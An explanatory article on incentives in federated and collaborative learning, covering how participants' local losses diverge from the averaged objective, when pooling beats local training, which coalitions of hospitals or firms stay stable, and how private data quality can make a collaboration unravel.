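# Incentives in Collaborative Learning When Each Participant Minimises Its Own Loss

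## What is collaborative learning, and where do participants' goals diverge?

Collaborative learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model together without sharing their raw data. The best-known version is federated learning, a name that McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for training on data that stays on people's phones. Each participant trains its own copy of the model and sends only the changes to a server, which combines them into one improved model for everybody. Groups of hospitals and groups of banks now use the same method. The standard procedure looks for the model with the lowest average error across all participants, but each participant would rather have the model with the lowest error on its own data, which can be a different model.

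Rare diseases show why participants would train a model together. *Training Together, Diagnosing Better* (Brull, Aguti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for diagnosing collagen VI-related dystrophies, which are inherited muscle disorders. The model classifies microscope images of skin cells as coming from a healthy person or from someone with one of three kinds of mutation. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had 300 images and University College London (UCL) had 31. A model's F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model finds more of the cases in each class and raises fewer false alarms. The NIH's model scored 0.75 and UCL's scored 0.58 when each trained alone, while the model they trained together, without exchanging images, scored 0.82.

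The two gains are hard to compare because all three models were tested on the same 24 images, 20 of which came from the NIH. UCL's increase from 0.58 to 0.82 therefore mostly reflects better performance on NIH images. The four UCL images provide very little evidence about whether the model improved for UCL's own patients, which is what a self-interested UCL would care about.

Data can be scarce for common conditions too. In *Exploring the limits of localization*, a study of models that predict acute kidney injury, five of 23 hospitals had too few cases to train their own model for at least one severity of the condition.

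### One round of federated averaging

The UCL and NIH teams used federated averaging, the algorithm from the 2016 Google paper. It and its variants are still among the most popular in practice, according to Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*. A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which is a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. One round goes roughly as follows, in the template that Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) give in their survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*:

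1. The server chooses the participants for this round and sends each of them the current weights.
2. Each participant trains on its own data. It computes the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise its loss fastest), moves the weights a small step the opposite way, and repeats.
3. Each participant returns an update, meaning its new weights or the difference between new and old.
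4. The server averages the updates, and the result is the starting model for the next round.

In the original algorithm the average is a weighted one. If participant $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples and returns weights $w_{t+1}^k$, the next model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

Averaging models' weights doesn't always produce a good model, and it matters whether the models started from the same weights. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights, the averaged model performed badly. When the two models started from the same weights and then trained on separate sets of 600 images, the averaged model beat both.

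If every participant takes one step per round, using all its data, then averaging the returned weights is exactly the same as taking one step that lowers the average loss. Taking more local steps saves communication (it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in the Google experiments), but the match is then only approximate. In both cases, the procedure is meant to lower the average loss.

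### The average loss and a participant's own loss

Write $f(\theta; z)$ for the loss of a model $\theta$ on one example $z$, and $D_i$ for the distribution that participant $i$'s data come from. Participant $i$'s local loss is its expected loss on its own kind of data, and the global objective is the average of the local losses over all $N$ participants:

$$F_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_i}\left[f(\theta; z)\right], \qquad F(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(\theta).$$

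In practice, participants collect data from their own patients or customers, so their local losses can differ. If all the examples were pooled and distributed at random, the local losses would be the same function in expectation, and the participants' goals would not conflict.

A model with a single weight $x$ is enough to show the consequence. Take two participants with local losses

$$F_1(x) = x^2, \qquad F_2(x) = 3(x-2)^2 .$$

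These are two of the four losses in an example from *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024), with a constant removed. Participant 1's loss is lowest at $x = 0$ and participant 2's at $x = 2$. The global objective is $F(x) = 2x^2 - 6x + 6$, which is lowest at $x = 1.5$. Suppose training starts at $x = 0$, each participant takes one step per round with step size 0.1, and the server takes the plain average.

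| Round | Participant 1 returns | Participant 2 returns | Pooled model | $F_1$ | $F_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 5.88 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 1.44 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 1.38 | 2.04 |
| in the limit | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

Participant 1 starts with its ideal model, and every round makes it worse off. The pooled model settles at 1.5 because the two participants' gradients there, 3 and −3, cancel. Since neither gradient is zero, both participants would still like to move the model, in opposite directions, and they keep returning 1.2 and 1.8 for as long as training continues.

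The compromise also depends on the server's averaging rule, which sets how much each participant's loss counts. If participant 1 held three quarters of the data and the server used the data-weighted average, the pooled model would settle at $x = 1$, with losses of 1 for participant 1 and 3 for participant 2. Under the 2016 rule, the NIH would carry about 91% of the weight in its collaboration with UCL.

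How much of this conflict arises in practice depends on the kind of heterogeneity, meaning how the participants' data differ. If two hospitals use different microscopes but would give any image the same diagnosis, a flexible enough model could in principle serve both perfectly. But sometimes the right answer for the same input differs between participants. Avent and colleagues give the example of next-word prediction, where personal and regional habits vary, so no single model can minimise everyone's local loss however much data they pool. Medical images can fall between these cases. About 36% of UCL's images showed one type of mutation, exon skipping, against 24% at the NIH, and the best guess for an ambiguous image depends on what is common locally.

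The one-weight example leaves out the reason to collaborate. Participant 1 would do perfectly well alone only because it knows its loss curve exactly. A hospital with 31 images has only a noisy estimate of its curve, and other participants' data can improve that estimate even while pulling the model slightly away from the hospital's true optimum.

### A few institutions, or millions of phones

Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the "cross-silo" setting, the participants are organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them, and each can take part in every round. In the "cross-device" setting, they are up to ten billion phones or other devices. The server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices for each round and doesn't identify them individually. Each device will probably take part only once.

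Phone owners and organisations decide whether to take part in very different ways. Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better* explains that federated learning in its phone keyboard is on by default, that users can turn it off, and that it runs only while the phone is charging, on Wi-Fi and idle. Taking part places almost no burden on the owner, and one phone more or less hardly changes the model. Organisations negotiate their participation. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects. All of them described collaborations that run under legal contracts, and a single trusted party coordinated each deployment.

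Incentives matter in both settings, but they matter more between institutions, where each participant's data makes a visible difference and the participants may be business competitors. Institutions also take part round after round under a known name, and a server can keep a running reputation score only for participants it can recognise.

### Four decisions

Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, distinguish "obedient" participants, who follow the protocol without considering their own benefit, from "rational" ones, who depart from it when doing so benefits them. They consider obedient participants unrealistic. A rational participant has four decisions to make.

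Each participant has to decide whether to join, by comparing the pooled model with the one it could train on its own data, and with whom. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, imagine hospitals that each want to estimate how well a procedure works. More partners mean more data, but partners with different patients bias the estimate. A hospital would therefore like to choose its partners, but the ones it prefers may not want to join with it. This raises the separate question of whether any grouping is stable.

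Participants' goals can also diverge over how much to contribute. In *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026), each participant chooses how many of its examples to train on, so a hospital with 300 images might use 30. Contributing less is tempting because each update is a burden to its contributor but helps every participant (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025, *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*). Free-riding is the extreme case, in which a participant uses the pooled model while contributing little or nothing.

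The last decision is whether to report truthfully. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) treats computing an update and reporting one as separate steps in a training round. The reported update may be the computed one, a noisier version that protects privacy, or something the participant picked for its effect on the pooled model. The server cannot look inside the participant's computer to check. Participant 1 in the example above, which keeps returning 1.2 and getting 1.5 back, has a reason to consider returning a lower value.

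In the same paper, participants decide in every round whether to take part, so they can leave partway through.

### Terms for describing the outcome

Work on these decisions borrows its vocabulary from game theory. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, write participant $i$'s utility as the value of the model it gets, minus the cost of the data it contributes, plus any payment it receives (a negative payment is one it makes):

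$$u_i(s) = a_i(s) - c_i(s_i) + p_i(s),$$

where $s_i$ is the amount of data participant $i$ contributes and $s$ is the list of everyone's contributions.

A participant's outside option is the highest utility it could get by training alone on its own data. An arrangement is individually rational if no participant ends up below its outside option. Suppose a hospital training alone would get a model worth 0.60 at a cost of 0.10, for a utility of 0.50. In the group it gets a model worth 0.75, bears a cost of 0.15 and pays 0.05 to the others, for a utility of 0.55, so it should join. Some papers require only that utility not fall below zero. This is a much weaker condition, which the hospital would meet even if its utility in the group were 0.10, which is 0.40 less than it would get alone.

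A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per participant, in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. It is a prediction of where self-interested participants could settle, but another set of choices might suit them all better.

Welfare is the sum of everyone's benefits minus the sum of their costs. It measures the group as a whole, so it can be high even when one member would have done better alone. Payments are budget balanced if they add up to zero across the participants, so the server neither makes nor loses money. The other participants' payments must then offset the hospital's 0.05.

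### Self-interest and sabotage

None of the four decisions involves an intent to harm. Separate research covers malicious participants, and Chakarov and colleagues cite findings that a small fraction of them can damage a model with updates that look innocent. Unlike a saboteur, a self-interested participant wants the model to work well for itself and has to use the model it has distorted, so any harm to the others is a side effect.

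A better model or a well-chosen payment can change what a self-interested participant does, but it will do little about a saboteur who is willing to end up worse off. The server has to find and discard the saboteur's updates, which is harder when honest updates also disagree. In the example above, once the pooled model reaches 1.5, two honest participants send updates of equal size in opposite directions.

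The distinction between selfish and malicious participants is also less clear among competitors. A bank that profits when a rival's fraud detection gets worse has a purely selfish reason to act like a saboteur.

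## When does a participant get a better model by pooling than by training alone?

A participant with little data gets a noisy model if it trains alone, because the model fits chance features of the small sample. Pooling reduces this error, called variance, but adds another, called bias, because the model is also fitted to other participants' patients or customers, who may differ from its own. Pooling gives the participant a better model when it reduces variance by more than it adds bias.

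### The error formula

Donahue and Kleinberg calculate this trade exactly for their example of hospitals that assess a procedure. Each hospital's "model" is a single number, the procedure's average effect on its own patients. Hospital $j$ has a true mean, which it never observes, and $n_j$ measurements scattered around that mean. Two numbers describe the hospitals as a population:

- $\mu_e$ is the variance of a single measurement around its hospital's true mean, averaged over hospitals. It measures how noisy the data are.
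- $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true means from one hospital to another. It measures how much the hospitals really differ.

A hospital's error is the expected squared distance between its estimate and its true mean. For a hospital working alone, this is $\mu_e/n_j$. In a group, every member uses the data-weighted average of the hospitals' estimates. If the group has $N$ measurements in total, hospital $j$'s expected error is

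$$\frac{\mu_e}{N} + \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_{i\neq j} n_i^2 + (N-n_j)^2}{N^2}.$$

The left-hand term is the variance a single hospital would face if it had all $N$ measurements, so it is always smaller than $\mu_e/n_j$.

The right-hand term is the bias, which has two sources. First, every other hospital $i$ has weight $n_i/N$ and pulls the average towards its own true mean. These pulls are independent and partly cancel, so the formula squares each one before adding them. Second, hospital $j$ may be unusual, and because it has only $n_j/N$ of the weight, the average misses the remaining $(N-n_j)/N$ of whatever makes it different.

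### The threshold

The formula becomes much simpler if all $M$ hospitals have the same number of measurements, $n$. Then $N = Mn$, the sum over the other hospitals is $(M-1)n^2$, and $(N-n)^2$ is $(M-1)^2n^2$. Together they make $M(M-1)n^2$, and dividing by $M^2n^2$ leaves $(M-1)/M$. The error in the group is therefore

$$\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{\mu_e}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)\sigma^2 .$$

This is a weighted average of the error from training alone and $\sigma^2$. Pooling lowers everyone's expected error if $\sigma^2$ is the smaller of the two, which means $n < \mu_e/\sigma^2$, and raises everyone's if $n > \mu_e/\sigma^2$. The size of the group affects how much the hospitals gain or lose, but not whether they gain or lose.

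Donahue and Kleinberg use $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, so the threshold is 10 measurements.

| Measurements per hospital | Alone | Two together | Three together | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |

In a group of three the bias is 0.67 whether the hospitals have 5 measurements each or 25. With 5 each, pooling cuts the variance from 2 to 0.67, which is well worth that price. With 25 each there was only 0.4 of variance to begin with. The last column is 1 throughout because a very large group tells each hospital the average over all hospitals, and a typical hospital's squared distance from that average is $\sigma^2$. (Hospitals of unequal size can disagree about which group is best, which makes it harder to say which groups will hold together.)

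Much the same holds for linear regression, where the model has $D$ coefficients instead of one number. If the inputs follow the same normal distribution at every hospital, centred on zero, a hospital that trains alone has error $D\mu_e/(n_j-D-1)$. In the bias term, $\sigma^2$ becomes the sum of the coefficients' variances across hospitals, each multiplied by the average square of its input. Donahue and Kleinberg extend their results to the case where $n_j$ is much larger than $D$. For hospitals of equal size, the exact formulas also give a threshold, $n = D + 1 + D\mu_e/\sigma^2$. With ten coefficients and the same $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the threshold is 111 measurements, compared with 10 when the model is one number. Pooling therefore stays worthwhile up to larger sample sizes when the model has more coefficients, unless the hospitals' disagreements grow too. If each of the ten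 coefficients contributed 1 to $\sigma^2$, then $\sigma^2$ would be 10 and the threshold only 21. The theory does not cover neural networks.

### A good bet that some participants lose

The threshold applies to expected error, averaged over the hospital's possible true means as well as its possible measurements. Donahue and Kleinberg assume that a hospital knows how much data it has but not how far its true mean is from the average. They warn that a hospital far from the average could do much worse than expected.

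In the three-hospital example with 5 measurements each, suppose one hospital's true mean lies a distance $\delta$ from the average over all hospitals. Its expected error in the group is then $0.89 + 0.44\,\delta^2$, which exceeds its error alone, 2, once $\delta$ is larger than about 1.58. If the true means follow a normal distribution, roughly 11% of hospitals are that far out. Pooling hurts them, even though it lowers the expected error of a hospital that doesn't know its own $\delta$. With 25 measurements each, pooling raises the expected error of such a hospital, but about a quarter of hospitals are close enough to the average to benefit from it.

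A hospital doesn't know its $\delta$, because it is still trying to estimate its own true mean. It can set some data aside and test both models on them, but with few data that comparison is noisy too.

The theory also treats each participant's data as fixed, so nobody chooses how much to collect or contribute. It draws every participant's true mean from one population, so there are no clusters of similar hospitals that could find each other.

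### How often local training wins

Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, ran a simulation with 80,000 Reddit users as participants. They trained an averaged model to predict the next word in a post, using one month of posts with 150 to 500 per user, and a separate model for each user on that user's posts alone. They tested both on the last tenth of each user's posts, and the averaged model did worse than the user's own for 7,377 users (9.22%).

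These users wrote few, simple words in combinations that nobody else used, such as one phrase repeated over and over. They did not have more data than the rest. In the formula, their $\mu_e$ was low and their $\delta$ was high. Each user's test set had only 15 to 50 posts, so chance decided some of the individual comparisons and the 9.22% is approximate.

Yu and colleagues found that 7,377 of 80,000 users got a worse model by pooling than by training alone, and standard protections raised that share. Differential privacy, which caps each update and adds random noise so that the model reveals little about any one person, raised it to 21.16%. Replacing the average with the median, a defence against saboteurs, raised it to 52.15%. Both protections limit the influence of outliers, including honest but unusual users. The users who lost by pooling also had little bargaining power. When the researchers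 retrained the averaged model without them, its mean accuracy for the remaining users was 20.008%, against 20.021% for the original model trained on all 80,000.

There is evidence from hospitals of something like the sample-size threshold. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) uses 122,251 intensive-care stays from three US health systems. Its model represents each stay as a sequence of events and predicts 12 outcomes, such as death or the need for a ventilator. The scores below are ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a patient who will have the outcome above one who won't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

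| Health system | Stays | Trained alone | Federated averaging | All data in one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago | 22,000 | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.790 |
| Beth Israel Deaconess | 34,495 | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.808 |
| Northwestern | 65,756 | 0.794 | 0.790 | 0.802 |

Federated averaging helped none of the three, though the differences were about as large as the statistical uncertainty. When the researchers trained a site's own model on fewer stays, a model trained at the other two sites usually did better until the local model had roughly 3,000 training examples. The exact number varied by site and by measure, and all three sites had far more examples than that.

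However, the last column shows that putting all the data in one place improved the score everywhere, by 0.008 to 0.020. Averaging weights instead of pooling data lowered it by 0.011 to 0.024, which cancelled the gain. Averaging estimates loses nothing in Donahue and Kleinberg's model, but averaging neural network weights does reduce performance, so the practical threshold is probably lower than the variance and bias alone would suggest. Burkhart and colleagues put more of the blame on differences between the sites, and the gain from pooling the data outright was indeed small.

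How much the participants differ matters at least as much as how much data they have. In *Communication-Efficient Personalized Adaptation via Federated-Local Model Merging* (2026), 50 participants learned to sort images into 100 categories. Their own models had a mean accuracy of 57.1%, compared with 45.4% for the averaged model. In the same paper, five participants trained a language model to answer questions, and averaging beat local training for all five, by 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points.

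*Heterogeneity-Aware Personalized Federated Learning for Industrial Predictive Analytics* (2026) compares pooled and local training for four industrial participants. Local training gave three of them a lower median error than the pooled model, though in one case only slightly (0.291 against 0.294). Pooling cut the fourth participant's error from 0.582 to 0.282. The pooled model's errors were less spread out for all four, so a participant that worries more about occasional large mistakes than about the typical one might still prefer it.

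Joining can greatly reduce accuracy for a participant that is unlike the others. Kabgere and Shylaja SS (2026), in *Structural Negative Transfer in Federated Graph Neural Networks*, trained models on networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other. One participant whose network had an unusual structure lost more than half of its achievable accuracy by joining. They also looked for a warning sign that participants could compute before training. Harm was associated with how much a participant's pattern of links per item differed from the others', but the association weakened when they went from six participants to twenty, and they don't consider it a validated predictor.

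### Personalised models

Many recent comparisons also test personalisation, which gives each participant its own mixture of local and shared models and usually does better than a single pooled model. After Yu and colleagues adapted the averaged model to each user's own posts, only 28 users still did better with a model trained from scratch. In the image test with 50 participants, most personalised methods reached 61 to 65%, above both local training and averaging. In *Unlocking Multi-Site Clinical Data* (2026), a study of autism behaviour across clinics, a pooled model only matched local training, while a personalised model beat it.

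The strongest case for joining comes from *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a collaboration of 25 blood donation centres that predict iron deficiency from routine blood counts. Personalised training raised the mean ROC-AUC from 0.845 to 0.872 and improved the score at 24 centres. The remaining centre, which had the best local model, scored slightly lower. Weaker centres gained most, as the theory would predict, though this is partly because a centre whose local score was low by chance will tend to score higher under any method.

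*Graph-Based Dynamic Expert Selection for Personalized Federated Learning* (Mueller and Street, 2026) found far more participants who did worse by pooling than by training alone. It counted a participant as worse off if its score fell more than half a point below its local training score. The paper compared local training with five existing personalised methods and a new one, FedDES, in eight data settings, four of which the table shows. FedDES leaves every participant's model unchanged and chooses which participants' models to rely on for each input. FML, the existing method that came closest to beating local training everywhere, has each participant train a private model alongside a small shared one.

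| Data | Participants | FML's average gain over local training (points) | Worse off under FML | Worse off under the five existing methods | Worse off under FedDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care | 50 hospitals | +1.9 | 32% | 32–67% | 15% |
| Tumours in brain scans | 8 institutions | +1.0 | 21% | 21–71% | 8% |
| Images in different styles | 12 simulated | +4.0 | 19% | 19–72% | 0% |
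| Payment fraud | 5 simulated banks | −1.3 | 60% | 47–80% | 13% |

So a method can raise the average by four points and still leave a fifth of the participants worse off. The hospital figures are noisy, though, because a typical hospital had only about 150 stays in its test set, of which perhaps 20 ended in death. Predicting one more of those deaths correctly moves the hospital's score by about 2.5 points, five times the margin that Mueller and Street allow for noise. If two models were equally good, each would look worse than the other at close to half of such hospitals, so a share of 45% or 50% is weak evidence of harm. FedDES's 15% is harder to attribute to chance, since its average gain there was 6.9 points.

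All these comparisons test a participant's model on more of the same kind of data, which may favour local training. In *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025), each hospital's own model did best on that hospital's recordings, beating even a model trained on everyone's data in one place, but it failed on other hospitals' recordings. A hospital that expects new equipment or a different mix of patients therefore has a reason to pool that a test on its present data won't reveal. Hussaini, Theiß and Stein (2025), in *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose scoring each participant's model on both its own test data and everybody's combined. They weight the two scores equally, which suits a participant that expects its data to change a great deal. A participant that expects little change would give its own data much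 more weight.

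## Which groups of participants hold together?

Participants with equal amounts of data agree about whether to pool it, but those with unequal amounts can disagree about whom to join, and some groups will then break up.

Game theorists call this a hedonic game, meaning that each participant cares only about who is in its own group. In the hospital example, each hospital wants to minimise its expected error, which can be calculated from the error formula once the group's members are known. Some hedonic games have no stable outcome, because in every arrangement at least one participant wants to change groups.

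Donahue and Kleinberg use two tests of stability. A division into groups is core-stable if no set of participants could form a new group in which all of them would do better. It is individually stable if no single participant would gain by going alone or by moving to a group whose members would not be harmed by accepting it. Under both tests, a participant may leave even if its departure harms the members it leaves behind, though in practice a contract might restrict this.

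### Two small hospitals and a large one

Suppose hospitals a and b have 5 measurements each and hospital c has 25, with $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$ as before. The expected errors are as follows. (Pairing a with c is the mirror image of pairing b with c.)

| Grouping | Error of a | Error of b | Error of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| a with b, c alone | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
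| b with c, a alone | 2 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All together | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

Hospital c prefers to have exactly one small partner. The first partner cuts c's variance from 0.40 to 0.33 and adds 0.06 of bias, which is a small net gain. A second cuts the variance by another 0.05 but adds 0.07 of bias, so c does worse with two partners than with one. The small hospitals prefer to partner with each other, because if b joins c, c's data make up 25/30 of the model and b gets something close to c's own estimate.

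Only the grouping of a with b, and c alone, is stable:

- If all three are alone, a and b both gain by pairing up, from 2 to 1.50.
- If b is with c, then b gains by moving to a (from 1.72 to 1.50), and a is happy to accept. Hospital c loses slightly but cannot prevent it.
- If all three are together, c gains by leaving, and a and b also do better without c.
- If a is with b, neither of them wants to leave for c, where its error would be 1.72. Hospital c doesn't want to join them, because its error would rise from 0.40 to 0.41.

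However, each hospital's error is only 2 to 3% higher in the grand coalition of all three than in the stable grouping, so a contract that kept everyone in would do little harm here.

### Small and large participants in general

Donahue and Kleinberg prove three results about participants of two sizes that share one model. If both sizes are above a threshold of $\mu_e/\sigma^2$ measurements, the only core-stable outcome is that everybody trains alone. If both are at or below it, the grand coalition is core-stable. If the small participants are below it and the large ones above it, an individually stable grouping always exists, and they give a procedure for finding one. The procedure puts all the small participants together and adds large ones as long as each of them would rather be in the group than alone. If the small participants would do better without the large ones, the large ones all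 train alone.

A grouping found this way can fail to be core-stable. Donahue and Kleinberg's counterexample has 70 small participants, at least seven large ones, and noisier data ($\mu_e = 100$). Their reported errors imply that a small participant has 11 measurements and a large one 106. The procedure groups three large participants with the 70 small ones and leaves the other large ones to train alone. No single participant wants to move. But 68 of the small participants could form a new group with four of the large ones that train alone, which would lower the small ones' error from 1.1073 to 1.1053 and the large ones' from 0.9434 to 0.9431. All 72 would have to coordinate to reduce their error by at most 0.2%, so real institutions seem unlikely to bother.

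Two of the three cases extend to participants of any sizes, as long as they are all on the same side of the threshold. When arbitrary sizes fall on both sides of it, Donahue and Kleinberg leave open whether a core-stable grouping always exists. *ε-fractional Core Stability in Hedonic Games* (2023), which cites their model, weakens the requirement by allowing for a small fraction of possible groups that want to break away.

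### How far stable groupings are from the best one

A stable grouping need not have the lowest total error. In *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2021) measure a grouping's total error by adding up the participants' errors, each multiplied by that participant's number of measurements. This is the usual federated learning objective, up to a constant.

The best grouping turns out to be easy to find. Start with everybody alone, then add participants to one group from the smallest upwards, and stop at the first one whose error would rise by joining. The procedure works because of a convenient property of this model: a participant that is training alone wants to join a group exactly when its joining would lower the total cost (or leave it unchanged). Self-interest and the common good therefore agree about whether to join. They can still disagree about which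 group to join, as happens with three hospitals that have 1, 8 and 15 measurements:

| Grouping | Error of a (1) | Error of b (8) | Error of c (15) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 10 | 1.25 | 0.667 | 30 |
| b with c, a alone | 10 | 1.285 | 0.677 | 30.44 |
| a with c, b alone | 2.382 | 1.25 | 0.633 | 21.88 |
| a with b, c alone | 2.691 | 1.136 | 0.667 | 21.78 |
| All together | 1.834 | 1.253 | 0.670 | 21.92 |

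The grouping with the lowest overall loss pairs a with b. But a has a lower loss with c, and c accepts it, so a leaves b. The only individually stable grouping pairs a with c, and its overall loss is 1.0045 times the lowest.

Donahue and Kleinberg prove that this ratio, known as the price of anarchy, can never exceed 9. The proof compares the worst error a participant could have in a stable grouping with the best error it could have in any grouping. The worst is $\mu_e/n$, since a participant that did worse than this would go alone. With $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the comparison goes like this:

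- A participant with at least 5.5 measurements can never do better than half of $\mu_e/n$, so its worst error is at most twice its best.
- A participant with fewer than 5.5 can never get below $\sigma^2 = 1$, and its worst is $10/n$. The ratio stays within 9 as long as $n$ is at least 1.11.
- That leaves participants with a single measurement. If their partners have at least 3.33 measurements between them, their error is at most 7.5. Otherwise, a separate argument shows that the tiny participants can only be stable if they are all in one group, and the cost of a single such group is small enough to fit under the bound.

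The bound is probably loose, since the worst ratio in the worked example is 1.0045. If every participant is above the threshold, every stable grouping is also the best one. Putting everybody in one group, or leaving everybody alone, can be worse than the best grouping by an arbitrarily large factor, so letting participants form their own groups is safer than imposing either arrangement.

### Unravelling when data quality is private

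In Donahue and Kleinberg's model, nobody knows whose data are unusual. In practice, a participant may well know that its data are poor and prefer not to disclose it.

Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*, study this with a different model. All participants want the same thing, a model that works well on one target distribution, but each can only collect data from its own source, which deviates from the target. Participant $j$'s handicap $\theta_j$ is the largest difference, over all the models under consideration, between a model's error on $j$'s source and its error on the target. A participant that trains on $n$ samples has a guarantee that its error exceeds the best possible by at most

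$$2\left[\frac{\alpha}{(1+n)^{\gamma}} + \beta + \theta_j\right].$$

More samples shrink the first term, but nothing shrinks $\theta_j$. The value of $\beta$ depends on how complex the models are. In a group, $n$ becomes the total number of samples and $\theta_j$ becomes the average of the members' handicaps, weighted by how many samples each contributes. Every participant pays the same cost $c$ per sample and puts the same value $a$ on a unit of error.

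If the server knew all the handicaps, the rule that maximises welfare would admit everybody, take data only from the participants with the best data, and give everybody the model. The server would ask each contributor for samples until it was exactly as well off as it would be alone. Contributors with larger handicaps would have to give more, because they gain more from the others' data.

Suppose the server has to ask participants for their handicaps, and three contributing hospitals have true handicaps of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10.

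1. A contributor that declares a smaller handicap has to give fewer samples. All three therefore declare the smallest value the server considers possible, say 0.02, and the server asks them for equal amounts.
2. The server sets the amount so that a hospital whose data really were that good, in a group whose data really were that good, would break even. From Capitaine and colleagues' formulas, a contributor's gain over training alone is then $2a$ times the difference between how much it understated its own handicap and how much the contributors understated theirs on average.
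3. The hospitals understated by 0, 0.04 and 0.08, and the average is 0.04. The hospital with the best data is $0.08a$ worse off than it would be alone, so it leaves.
4. The average of the remaining two is 0.06. The second hospital, which had been breaking even, is now $0.04a$ worse off and leaves too.
5. Only the hospital with the worst data remains, and it is training alone.

The same thing happens if the server replaces each participant who leaves, because the contributor with the best data has always understated by less than average. Capitaine and colleagues prove in general that at every Nash equilibrium without randomised choices, the group is either empty or contains only the participant with the worst data. They compare this to the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot recognise a good car offer an average price, owners of good cars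 withdraw, and the average falls again.

The collapse depends on the server's rule as well as on data quality being private. The rule takes away everything a contributor gains from collaborating, so even a slight exaggeration by others makes it worthwhile to leave. The theorem doesn't cover a server that asks for less and lets contributors keep some of the gain. It therefore shows that one natural rule fails completely, not that collaboration must fail whenever data quality is private.

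Payments could fix the problem, but Capitaine and colleagues look for a remedy without money. Their server asks everyone who joins for a few samples and estimates each participant's handicap by comparing these with a few samples from the target distribution, ignoring what participants declare. For yes-or-no classification, the server flips the labels on the participant's samples, mixes them with the target samples and trains a classifier on the mixture. If the participant's data agree with the target, no classifier can fit both sets, because the same inputs have opposite labels. If a classifier fits both well, the participant's data must be very different from the target. The server uses these estimates to calculate how much each participant should contribute, and errs on the side of asking for too little so that an estimation mistake doesn't drive anybody away.

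With high probability, it is then a Nash equilibrium for everybody to join. Participants don't even need to know their own handicaps. But the remedy has demanding conditions:

- The server needs samples from the target distribution, and it needs to see some of each participant's actual data. Avoiding exactly that is usually the point of federated learning.
- Every participant has to value accuracy relative to data costs in the same way.
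- Participants have to judge a model by its guaranteed error, which can be far from its actual error.

The result also protects only against participants leaving one at a time. Several hospitals with good data could still gain by leaving together, and Capitaine and colleagues name core stability as a harder goal for later work. The remedy does not get a collaboration started either, because a hospital gains nothing by being the first to join. An empty group is therefore also an equilibrium.

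*Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game* (Hu, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) analyses how a group grows from nothing. Each participant has a fixed cost of joining, and joins if it expects the group to have enough samples to justify that cost. Suppose everybody expects 100 samples, and the participants who find that worthwhile bring 150. Next time everybody expects 150, and participants with higher costs join too. If only 60 samples turn up, expectations fall and the group shrinks. There is a tipping point above which the group grows by itself until it reaches a stable size, so the server needs to pay participants only until the group passes it. This analysis assumes that more samples always make the group more attractive, which is false for hospital c in the hospital example.

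### Rivals and conflicting data

Unlike hospitals a, b and c, businesses often mind if other participants do well. In *Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose FedEgoists, a method that forms groups under two rules. A participant may benefit from others only if it also benefits at least one other participant. No participant's data may help its competitor, either directly or through a chain of other participants.

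The server starts from two maps of the participants. One records whose data improve whose model, and by how much, which the server estimates with an auxiliary neural network. Where two participants' data conflict, there is simply no link. The other map records who competes with whom, which participants tell the server in confidence. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Find sets of participants that contain no competitors.
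2. Within each set, find groups in which help can travel from any member to any other along the links. Nobody in such a group is a free rider.
3. Merge groups, or add single participants to them, wherever this increases the members' total benefit without breaking either rule.

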